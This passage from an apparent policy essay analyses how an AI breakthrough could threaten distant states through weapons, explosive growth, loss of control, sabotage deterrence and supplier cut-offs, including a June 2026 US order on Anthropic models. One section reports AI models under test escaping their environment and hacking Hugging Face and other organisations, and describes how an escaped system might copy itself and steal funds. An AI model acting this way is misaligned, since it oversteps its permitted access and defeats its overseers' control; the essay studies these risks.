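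The analogy depends, though, on what the leading AI state could do to other states. Levy and Thompson's explanation requires that a sea power, whatever its intentions, be poorly equipped to seize another great power's territory or replace its government. A state whose AI was only a better product would meet that condition, but one whose AI could disable a country's defences, take over its government's networks or manipulate its politics might not. Levy and Thompson treat armies as the greatest danger because armies can impose a new political order. By their reasoning, a state that could do the same without sending an army should provoke the kind of resistance that dominant land powers met in Europe.

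A decisive advantage in AI would remove the protection that great powers had against sea powers. Britain could govern India, but governing France or Russia would have taken more troops and money than it could spare. Against a country with a decisive AI advantage, every other country would be closer to India's position than to France's. The alliances of great powers would then be the wrong precedent, even for today's great powers.

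Blagden's objection about islands also applies to AI. If other states tolerated Britain and the United States because of the water around them, an AI leader could not count on the same tolerance. But an AI leader's location would matter much less than the uses of its AI if those states were tolerant because navies are poor tools of conquest.

The leader's aims could also change. In *By Land or by Sea*, Paine (2025) credits Britain's rise to trade and industry and describes maritime power as a strategy that a country can abandon. Paine warns that the United States could revert to continental habits by putting up barriers, threatening its neighbours and undermining global institutions. Even when the leader means well, its allies worry that it will withdraw its protection. Gartzke and Lindsay (2020) argue that navies extend a state's influence far from home but make its commitments more ambiguous.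 A fleet defending an ally can leave, and a government that protects its allies with AI systems run from its own territory could withdraw them even faster.

The timing of resistance would also differ. European states could wait until a land power approached hegemony, because armies took months or years to conquer a continent and a coalition could form in the meantime. A state that waited for equally clear evidence about an AI leader might find the lead already too large to reverse.

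Past cyber attacks are a better guide to which states an AI leader would target than to how limited the damage would be. The leader would probably use its advantage first against states it already had disputes with. But a breakthrough could weaken some of the causes of the restraint that Valeriano and Maness observed. They argue that states hold back partly because they fear retaliation, including military retaliation, and because a victim can study a cyber weapon and reuse it. A leader with much better defences would have less to fear from either. Governments have also had to choose their targets because skilled people are scarce. AI that did the work of those people would let a leader attack many states at once.

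The targets might also be far from the leading state. Most states' disputes are local, but the United States and China have disputes and commitments far from home. Iran was a target even though it is about 10,000 kilometres from Washington.

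## What harm an AI breakthrough could do at any distance

A breakthrough could hurt a distant state in four main ways. The leading state might develop weapons that defeat nuclear retaliation, or lesser weapons that can still cripple a country. Its economy might grow to outweigh all the others. Or its developers might lose control of the AI system.

Harm from the leader's weapons or wealth is mostly selective, because the leader can choose whom to attack and whom to trade with. An AI system that no one controlled would do shared harm, which reaches every state regardless of its relations with the leader.

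### Weapons

Superintelligence is AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that such AI would speed up every kind of military research, and distinguishes two levels of advantage that could result.

The higher level, called a strategic monopoly, is a decisive advantage. The leader would need a way to attack a nuclear power without suffering a nuclear strike in return. AI might help it find submarines at sea, locate mobile missile launchers on land, or run a missile defence good enough to stop any missiles that survived the first attack.

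Nuclear-armed states have the most to lose from such a monopoly. Russia can deter an American attack today but might not be able to afterwards. Kenya has no nuclear deterrent to lose, but it might still suffer indirectly, because the nuclear powers' fear of one another now limits what any of them can do to third countries.

Subnuclear dominance, the lower level, would leave nuclear deterrence intact. It could come from a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, electromagnetic pulse devices or new kinds of drones. A nuclear power could still threaten nuclear retaliation against the worst attacks, but a country with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed protector could not. For most of the world, these weapons may therefore matter more than the ability to find submarines.

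Cyberweapons can be targeted only up to a point, because countries with no quarrel between them run the same software. This is how NotPetya spread from Ukraine to Maersk. Qing Yuan (2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay in the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, describes several incidents in 2026 involving flaws in widely used open-source AI models. A single flaw harmed companies in dozens of countries, and conflicting national rules on disclosure delayed the response. Hendrycks and colleagues add that power and water systems may go for years without security updates. A state leading in AI could unintentionally damage a friendly country's power grid by releasing a self-spreading weapon against an enemy that used the same control software.

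### Economic growth

A state could also come to dominate others without attacking anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an avowedly speculative essay from a research organisation in Oxford, considers what would happen if AI and robots could do nearly all work. A country could then turn output into more labour, which would produce more output, and so on. Growth would speed up as the economy got larger. The essay models this with the equation

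Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. At any moment the growth rate is k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose one country starts with an output of 100 and another with 50, and the larger one is growing at 3% a year.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
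| 0 | 100 | 50 | 67% |
| 20 | 250 | 71 | 78% |
| 30 | 1,000 | 91 | 92% |
| 33 | 10,000 | 99 | 99% |

With ordinary exponential growth at equal rates, the larger country's share would have stayed at 67%. The equation gives infinite output four months after year 33, so it could describe only a limited period. The smaller country has nearly doubled its output by then, and its people may be better off, but it has lost almost all its share of the two countries' combined output.

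Trade complicates this, because countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if the other three quarters traded among themselves, they would outgrow it. Forethought estimates that if the American share rose as Britain's did during the Industrial Revolution, it would reach about 70%, enough to outgrow the rest of the world. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) also compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, which made industrialising countries grow faster than the rest. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth that much.

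This harm would fall on some states and not others, probably in whole groups. Forethought thinks the most likely version is a bloc of the United States and its allies that extends today's export controls on AI chips and outgrows authoritarian countries. States outside the bloc might see few signs of hostile intent beforehand, since a country can grow quickly without threatening anyone.

### Loss of control

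Hendrycks and colleagues describe several ways in which people could lose control of AI. Governments and companies might hand over more and more decisions until they could no longer take them back. Somebody might release a dangerous system on purpose, or AI systems that design their own successors might improve too fast for safeguards to keep up. A system that escaped could copy itself to data centres in many countries and steal money to pay for its operations.

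Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that such a system could harm people without being hostile, for instance by using up resources they need while pursuing some other goal. How likely this is remains disputed. In a 2023 survey they cite, 40% of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043 at 50% or more.

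Minor escapes have already happened. In July 2026 the American developer OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had relaxed their safety restrictions but given them no direct access to the internet. According to *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (Zhong Yan, 2026), a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, the models broke out of the test environment and inferred that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, might hold material about the test. They then found a way into its servers to look for it.

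OpenAI's models ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems. Days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced that its models had hacked three other organisations during testing, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). Meta has disclosed similar incidents.

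The damage was small compared with the catastrophes that Hendrycks and colleagues fear, and the incidents don't show that a more capable system would cause one. They are better evidence of which targets an escaped system might choose. The states in Valeriano and Maness's records launched their cyber attacks out of existing rivalries, whereas OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face because it seemed to hold something useful for their task. A company in Brazil or Japan with the same material could have been the target instead.

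Friendly governments have reason to object too. Most European Union members are American allies, yet the EU could open investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks as early as December. These could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

### The argument that every state is equally threatened

If distance no longer matters, one possible conclusion is that a breakthrough threatens all states alike. The argument runs as follows:

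1. A breakthrough would give the leader a decisive advantage.
2. The advantage would work at any distance.
3. No other state could trust the leader not to use it.
4. A breakthrough would therefore threaten every other state about equally, and all of them should resist it.

Recent writing on AI races supports parts of this argument, but mostly for great powers. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state that lost control of its AI would endanger "all states", while one that kept control of a very capable AI would threaten the survival of "its peers". The United States has few peers, and Portugal and Kenya are not among them, so only the claim about loss of control clearly covers those two countries.

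*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that racing to build superintelligence is extremely dangerous if superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage. The paper takes that assumption from people who want the United States to race, and doesn't try to prove it. If the assumption is true, rivals would have reason to attack the project before it succeeded, and a system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also endanger its makers if they lost control of it. The analysis centres on the United States, China and Russia.

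### Whether a lead would be decisive

Katzke and Futerman argue that AI would give a state a decisive military advantage only if it produced a very rapid leap in military capability and undermined nuclear deterrence. If capability improved gradually, other states could build similar systems and keep up.

A follower may be able to copy quickly what the leader had to discover, which Forethought considers the strongest objection to the idea that one country could outgrow the rest. Chinese developers already publish models that anyone can download. One such model, Kimi K3, came fourth of 189 in an independent ranking, according to Zhou Li (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, a Chinese commentary openly proud of the country's progress. But public rankings can understate a lead because they leave out unreleased models. One of the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased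 and more capable than the company's flagship.

Imitation might also get harder once AI does the research. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that leaks and spying would then end, because no human employee would know the important secrets. On this view, even a small country with a long enough head start could outgrow the world unless others attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo.

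A short lead in time could become a large lead in capability. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, the copies would do a decade's work in a year. A rival one year behind would then trail by ten years of progress at the old pace. If the rival reached the same starting point a year later and sped up equally, it would still reach each later stage only a year after the leader.

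The leader would have that year to turn designs into usable force, and factories may not be fast enough. Sceptics cited by Rendall and colleagues point out that even brilliant ideas have to be procured and produced. If new missile interceptors took three years to build, a rival one year behind would have two years to develop countermeasures with similar AI. The political scientist James Fearon argues that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome some countermeasures to a disarming strike.

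A state leading in AI would find it hard to protect itself from a nuclear rival's retaliation. Suppose the rival has 200 warheads and the leader destroys 95% of them in a surprise attack, leaving ten. If the leader's defences have an independent 90% chance of stopping each one, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. To bring that chance below 5%, the defences would have to stop each warhead about 99.5% of the time. A leader unwilling to lose a single city would need both the attack and the defences to work almost perfectly, without being able to rehearse the war.

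Rendall and colleagues doubt that people can know in advance whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. They suggest that speculating about it might be like gorillas pondering how humans could defeat them. That is a good reason neither to rule out a decisive advantage nor to assume one.

Physical limits are less of an obstacle to cyber attacks, which need no new factories or forces near the target. Occupying a country would still take soldiers or robots, and ships and bases to support them. A state that leads in AI could therefore cause blackouts on any continent even if it were well short of a decisive advantage.

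### Whether other states would notice

States can resist a breakthrough only if they know it is coming. Hendrycks and colleagues expect satellites to spot a large AI project's data centres easily, but satellites can't show what the software can do. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. So two governments could see the same data centres and disagree about whether a breakthrough was near.

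Developers have trouble observing their own systems. Anthropic learned of its three incidents only after reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, so a foreign intelligence service probably would not have known sooner.

Governments could underestimate or overestimate the threat. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make them slow to resist. But in a crisis, a government that wrongly believed its nuclear forces were about to become useless might be quick to strike. Even if every state were equally threatened, some could therefore be willing to sacrifice far more or far less than their actual danger warrants.

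### From ability to intention

Even if the state leading in AI could harm every other state, it wouldn't necessarily want to. Sea powers and cyber attackers could reach far more states than they chose to attack.

Some supporters of an American lead have particular targets in mind. Katzke and Futerman quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who called in 2024 for a coalition of democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority". China would have obvious reasons to fear that plan, while Japan, an American ally and a democracy, could reasonably expect to benefit from it.

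The case for distrust is that intentions can change, perhaps because of the breakthrough itself. Katzke and Futerman argue that an AI able to overpower other countries would also give whoever controlled it enormous power at home, probably more than democratic checks could contain. An ally that trusted today's American government might face a very different one afterwards. The ally would also be much less able to resist, because a country with a decisive advantage would no longer need its help.

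This gives every state some reason for concern, but not equally. Iran has to fear intentions the United States already has, while Japan has to fear intentions the United States might develop. The argument for equal threat holds only if those two dangers are about the same size, and its premises don't show that they are.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if one superpower came close to dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and that fear of sabotage would discourage any state from seeking dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the AI superpowers.

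A rival could start with espionage and then secretly tamper with a model's training. If that failed, it could launch an open cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre or threaten other targets. To keep this from turning into a general war, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states make clear which acts would provoke which responses, put large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that rivals can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service.

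Rendall and colleagues are less sure that this would work. Cyber attacks might not stop a project, and both leading AI countries have nuclear weapons. They find it hard to imagine either country going to war over activity that looks harmless. But they recall that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and think a state might take that risk again if it could see that a rival's AI was improving explosively. Katzke and Futerman add that a government might gamble on a limited attack, believing that the other side would not respond with nuclear weapons.

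Sabotage on this scale is mainly an option for great powers. Few other states could penetrate a heavily guarded AI project, and fewer still could survive the retaliation. If China disabled an American project that was about to escape control, Brazil and Kenya would benefit without having done anything, but they would also suffer if the attack led to a nuclear war.

### Why shared harm is different

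Harm that reaches every state reduces the relative difference in risk between the leader's allies and its rivals. Suppose, using invented probabilities, that the leader has a 20% chance of gaining a decisive advantage. If it does, it has a 50% chance of using that advantage against a rival and a 2% chance of using it against an ally, and either victim would lose 100. The rival's expected loss is 10 and the ally's is 0.4, a ratio of 25 to 1. A separate 5% chance that the leader loses control of its AI and every state loses 100 would raise the rival's expected loss to 15 and the ally's to 5.4, a ratio of less than 3 to 1. More than nine tenths of the ally's expected loss would then come from an accident that its alliance with the leader does nothing to prevent. If the chance of losing control were only 0.1%, the rival's expected loss would still be about 20 times the ally's.

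Prominent figures in rival countries have begun to describe this danger in similar terms. In a November 2026 essay in *Qiushi*, Qing Yuan warns that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that rapidly self-improving AI could develop goals people did not intend and even threaten human survival. Qing Yuan adds that AI's risks cross borders quickly and are more than any single country can manage. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, an analyst of Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. However, the essay may express only the journal's view, and it does not call for slower development. Four days after it appeared, President Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, though China's record of their meeting gives little detail.

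Shared harm could also come from developers other than the leader. Zhong blames the Hugging Face incident on America's market-led approach and weak attention to safety. But Thorbecke (2026) notes in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that China has nearly 1,000 large language models, and that Chinese researchers and officials acknowledge similar risks. A 2020 survey found 72 projects in 37 countries trying to build AI with general human abilities. Rendall and colleagues warn that when many developers each judge what is safe, the least cautious one may determine the outcome. Stopping the leader would then still leave the danger from other developers.

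Balancing can make this danger worse. A state that responds to a neighbour's tanks by building its own usually becomes safer from invasion, but a state that rushes to match a rival's dangerous AI adds another project that could go wrong and puts pressure on the rival to cut corners. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should stay well ahead because a comfortable lead would leave time for safety work. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumed both that Washington would use the time that way and that China would let it get so far ahead.

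Katzke and Futerman think that the two superpowers face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer that neither raced but will race if it expects the other to. States that feared only the leading state's intentions could arm or join an alliance against it, but states that fear an accident have more reason to pay for inspections and safety research, including in countries they consider enemies.

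## Exposure through economic and technological dependence

A state that leads in AI can harm other states without attacking them, by refusing to supply something they rely on. The amount of harm varies greatly between states and depends little on distance. Dependence on the leader could therefore replace proximity in Walt's theory.

### How trade becomes a weapon

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) that trade gives a state power over its partners because it can threaten to stop trading. The threat is more serious when a partner gains more from the trade and would find it harder to buy or sell elsewhere. Hirschman's main case was Nazi Germany's trade with smaller European countries. In 1938 more than half of Bulgaria's foreign trade was with Germany, while less than 2% of Germany's was with Bulgaria, so ending the trade would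 have hurt Bulgaria far more.

In *Power and Interdependence* (1977), Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye distinguish between sensitivity, the immediate harm from a cut-off, and vulnerability, the harm that remains after a state has had time to find substitutes. In their example, two countries each import 35% of their oil. They are equally sensitive to a price rise, but if only one can switch to domestic supplies at moderate cost, the other is more vulnerable.

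The same distinction applies to AI. Suppose a country's firms produce 100 without AI, 140 with the best foreign model and 130 with a free alternative. If the foreign supplier cuts them off, their output falls to 100 until they can switch, so their sensitivity is 40. After they switch, their output is still 10 lower than before the cutoff, so their vulnerability is 10. If the free alternative had raised output only to 105, sensitivity would still be 40 but vulnerability would be 35.

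*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, argues that international networks tend to grow around a few hubs, and that a state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it and cut others off. Its best-known example is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative whose messages banks use to arrange international payments. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money. In 2012, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

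The companies that sell the most capable AI models are hubs of this kind. Customers use the models over the internet, on servers the companies control. A government with authority over such a company can order it to stop serving foreign users, and might also be able to demand records of what those users asked. Anthropic, for example, keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate attempts to get around the model's safeguards. Neither power weakens with distance, so a company in San Francisco can cut off users in Canberra as easily as users in Ottawa.

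Anyone can download an open model and run it on their own computers, so its developer has neither power. A state's exposure to a cut-off therefore depends partly on how good open models are.

### The order of June 2026

The closest thing to a test of this kind of exposure came in June 2026, when the United States barred all foreigners from using two of the most capable AI models.

Two months earlier, Anthropic had given about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that these partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws. On 2 June the company extended access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Chatham House's *The US government’s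 latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the European Union also received an offer of access in early June, after weeks of negotiation.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of trusted partners, while the public got Fable 5, which had much stronger ones. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the order as apparently the first export control aimed at specific AI models rather than chips or other hardware. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

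The government cited national security. It feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, or get around the safeguards that stop them from helping with attacks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that less capable models could do the same, including Kimi K2.7, an open Chinese model. If so, the order did little to keep that ability from America's enemies.

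The European Commission said the controls should not discriminate against partners, according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk". She said the episode showed why Europe needed technological sovereignty and urged quick action to reduce its dependence on foreign technology.

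The British government spent the weekend lobbying the White House for an exemption, but a source close to Trump told The Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Few countries had a better claim, since Britain's AI Security Institute was one of only a handful of organisations to have tested both models before their release, as a minister told the House of Lords on 16 June (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In July a parliamentary committee warned that British scientists could lose important technologies "at a whim", according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026).

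Some customers turned to substitutes. Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions* reports that American companies' use of Chinese AI services surged in June. The Information heard from developers who felt let down when they lost access to Fable 5 after building products on it. But the order was only one reason to switch. Fortune (2026) reported four days after the order that Chinese models were already the four most used on OpenRouter, a platform for accessing different models. Chinese models were also much cheaper. The evidence is mainly about developers and American companies, so it is a poor guide to how easily a foreign hospital or ministry could have switched.

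On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. It also promised to give the government earlier access to new models, share information about jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research.

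Foreign organisations had to wait longer for Mythos 5. On 1 July the EU was still discussing access, although it did have OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) adds that the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again.

### What the order is evidence of

The order made no distinction between allies and enemies, but in practice it affected allies more because Anthropic already did not offer its models in China or Russia. A supplier can cut off only the states it supplies, which are usually allies or neutral countries. Good relations with the leader can therefore make a state more exposed to this kind of harm, because they lead it to depend on the leader.

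Even so, the order is weak evidence of how much harm a cut-off would do. Foreign users were without Fable 5 for 19 days, which is too short to reveal much about vulnerability. Even the immediate harm was limited, because Anthropic's other models kept working and Fable users could go back to Claude Opus 4.8. The Next Web reports that British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers had built Fable 5 into their work, but the model had been available to the public for only three days.

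The political effects were clearer than the economic ones. The British minister told the Lords that the government was investing £1.6 billion in the country's own AI capabilities, including £500 million directly in British AI companies. Those plans predated the order, and the sum is about 0.05% of Britain's annual GDP, or a fiftieth of its annual defence spending. The investment also differs from balancing against a feared rival, because the government wanted the American models back and had no reason to pay to stop the company making them.

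### The frontier premium and four possible worlds

A much longer cut-off, or one from a much better system, could cost far more. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026), an article for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, offers a way to judge when. Middle powers are states with real economic or diplomatic weight but no frontier AI developer of their own. Their best strategy depends on how fast AI improves and on the frontier premium, the gap in usefulness between the best systems and open or cheap alternatives. Combining fast or slow progress with a large or small premium gives four scenarios.

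| Progress | Frontier premium | Scenario | Who is most exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Large | Chokepoint World | States that need the leader's AI and supply nothing the leader needs |
| Slow | Large | Tiered Access | States outside the leader's favoured group |
| Fast | Small | Transform or Die | States that adopt AI slowly or sell work that AI can do |
| Slow | Small | Adopt for Advantage | Few states, and mainly those that neglect to use AI |

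In Chokepoint World, one company or a small group has systems that others cannot easily copy, and the United States has the means and motive to restrict them. Winter-Levy expects national security agencies to push for strict limits on models with strong cyber and military abilities, while allies lobby for special access. Third countries could lose access even if Washington has no dispute with them. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* points out that a government which expects AI to bring military victory will also guard its systems from third parties, so that its main rival cannot get them.

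If progress is slower and the best systems command a large premium, the leader can sell those systems to some countries and older ones to the rest. A state's exposure then depends mostly on its relations with the leader. The state also has more time to bargain or to build its own systems, and it loses less by using last year's model for a year.

Losing access to the best AI model hardly matters to a state that can download one almost as good. But if progress is fast, whole industries may have to change quickly, and states that can't keep up will fall behind no matter who supplies their models. Slow progress gives them time to adapt.

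An AI breakthrough, by definition, puts one state well ahead and can't be copied quickly, so it implies a large premium. Therefore, only Chokepoint World and Tiered Access describe what a breakthrough would do to dependent states.

Winter-Levy acknowledges that the two variables are also connected. Faster progress makes a six-month lead worth more, so a state could become much more vulnerable even if free models stayed six months behind the best ones.

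### How large the premium is now

For ordinary work, the most advanced AI models have often had only a small advantage over other models in 2026. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Fortune (2026) describes companies that further train free open models on specialised data because they don't need the best system for everything.

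Prices are evidence that the premium was above zero. Fortune (2026) reported in July that one million tokens of output, or roughly 750,000 words, cost $50 from Fable, $4.40 from the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $0.87 from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Customers who paid 57 times DeepSeek's price presumably found Fable much more useful for at least some tasks. The comparison is rough, since models use different numbers of tokens for the same job.

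The advantage of leading models over free ones has probably been larger in cybersecurity. In May Dario Amodei put China six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within a similar period. A state that fears attacks on its power grid might care a great deal about those months, even if its banks could manage well with a free model.

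These figures describe models that companies sell, so they don't show how large the premium would be after a breakthrough, when the leader might keep its best system for its own use. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* expects the period in which American leadership can shape how AI spreads to be short and probably shrinking. A breakthrough would reverse that trend.

### Where the computing power is

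Even a free model needs chips to run on, and most of the world's AI computing power is in two countries. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) estimated that in March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the computing power in its dataset, China 15%, and all other countries roughly 10%. The dataset covered only a tenth to a fifth of the world total, so the exact shares are uncertain. Oxford University researchers found the same year that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI.

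A state without enough computing power of its own has to rent it, often from the same country that supplies its models. If Kenya lost access to an American model, it could download a free Chinese one, but it might still need an American cloud company or chips that Washington controls to run that model for millions of people. In that case, the Chinese model would reduce Kenya's vulnerability much less than one would expect from its quality.

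Having a data centre on its own soil makes a country less exposed, though it may not be enough. The United States has backed data centres in Norway and the United Arab Emirates. The Norwegian and Emirati governments could seize the buildings if Washington ordered a cut-off, but they might still need American software, repairs and replacement chips. If an American company's model ran there, the company would probably have to obey an American order about who could use it.

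### Holding a chokepoint

A few small countries control something the AI leaders need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips. Winter-Levy argues that controlling such a chokepoint is valuable in almost every scenario, and most valuable where AI poses the largest economic and political risks to middle powers.

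Control of a chokepoint reduces a country's exposure because the country can hurt a supplier that cuts it off. Suppose the United States would gain 5 by denying a country its best AI, but the country could impose a loss of 20 by withholding parts. The United States would do better to keep supplying it. If the country could impose a loss of only 1, the United States would still gain by cutting it off. The Netherlands could therefore be much less exposed than a larger economy that used just as much American AI but supplied nothing important in return.

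The June order is a reason to doubt that this protection is automatic, since it applied to Dutch and Taiwanese citizens like all other foreigners. Perhaps neither government had time to react, or neither thought 19 days without a new model was worth contesting. But American officials evidently did not consider those chokepoints a reason to exempt the two countries in advance.

Chokepoints have other weaknesses. Withholding chipmaking machines slows the next generation of data centres, whereas a leader can cut off access to a model the same day. ASML also depends on American components, and the United States has already used its influence to restrict the company's sales to China. If Taiwan withheld chips from the United States, it would antagonise the country it relies on for help against China. A leader that already had enough chips for a breakthrough might be able to wait out an embargo.

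Middle powers have so far mostly offered cooperation instead of threatening to withhold supplies. In late June, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of minerals and AI components, while Washington was restricting their access to the best American models. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI company Cohere told Axios that governments were concluding they should work with the American system where they could and "build around what we can't".

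### China as the other supplier

States that switch to Chinese models still depend on a foreign supplier. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, AI agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers and would simplify licensing for future open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

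Under these rules, China would have less power over current users than the United States had in June. No government can recall a model that people abroad have already downloaded, so these users' sensitivity to a Chinese cut-off is close to zero. Their vulnerability would grow with time, because if Beijing stopped approving new open releases, a Brazilian company could keep its old model, but that model would fall further behind each month.

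The draft could also cause the frontier premium to grow. The premium has stayed small partly because Chinese companies give away models close to the best. If a Chinese laboratory made a breakthrough, Beijing would have the same motives as Washington to withhold it from other countries, and the draft would give it a legal means to do so. States that now play the two suppliers off against each other could then find neither willing to sell its best system.

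### Whether suppliers can afford to cut customers off

One objection is that the dependence is mutual. AI companies need foreign customers to pay for their data centres, and each cut-off encourages those customers to buy elsewhere. An industry analyst told Fortune in June that the American ban was "a great move for China". More than 80 cybersecurity leaders, including some at the American companies Nvidia and Adobe, signed a letter asking Washington to drop the restrictions.

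Forethought argues that AI creates value only in combination with other things, most of which it estimates are outside the United States. It therefore expects much of the gain from AI to go to other countries, as long as they have access to it. It recommends that middle powers use frontier AI widely, because AI companies would lose more by cutting off a large customer. It also recommends that these countries host secure data centres in return for guaranteed access.

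Hirschman would answer that mutual dependence can still be very unequal. Suppose an AI supplier earns 2 a year from each of 50 countries, and each country would lose 10 a year without the service. The supplier would lose 100 a year by cutting off all 50, but only 2 by cutting off one, while that country would lose 10. The supplier's need for customers in general therefore gives little protection to any single customer.

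The June order was costly to American business because Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans and had to disconnect everyone. That may help explain why the order was short, although the government said it lifted the order because the company had dealt with the security risks. If AI companies learn to verify nationality, a later government could punish one country at little cost to American business.

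Customers could protect themselves by acting together. If all 50 countries stopped buying whenever the supplier cut off any one of them, every cut-off would cost the supplier 100. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) similarly argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but that together they can keep some freedom of choice. But each country would be tempted to go on buying while the others boycotted the supplier.

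There is also disagreement about whether heavier use makes a country safer. In *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, the competition economist Cristina Caffarra (2026) argues that proposals to tie European industry to American AI companies would lead to further capture. In the example above, a country that doubled its use would become a more valuable customer, since the supplier's loss would rise from 2 to 4, but also a more exposed one, since its own loss would rise from 10 to 20. Forethought's advice works best for a country whose business is a large share of the supplier's income, or that holds something else the supplier wants.

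A breakthrough would probably make the relationship more unequal. A company whose AI could run other businesses on its own might earn more by competing with foreign firms than by selling to them. If its government also expected a decisive advantage, lost sales would matter little.

### Lost export income

A state can also be harmed when AI does its people's work more cheaply, even if no one refuses to sell it anything. An American bank that pays a call centre in Manila might replace it with software. The bank has no quarrel with the Philippines, an American ally, and the software company may never have considered the country.

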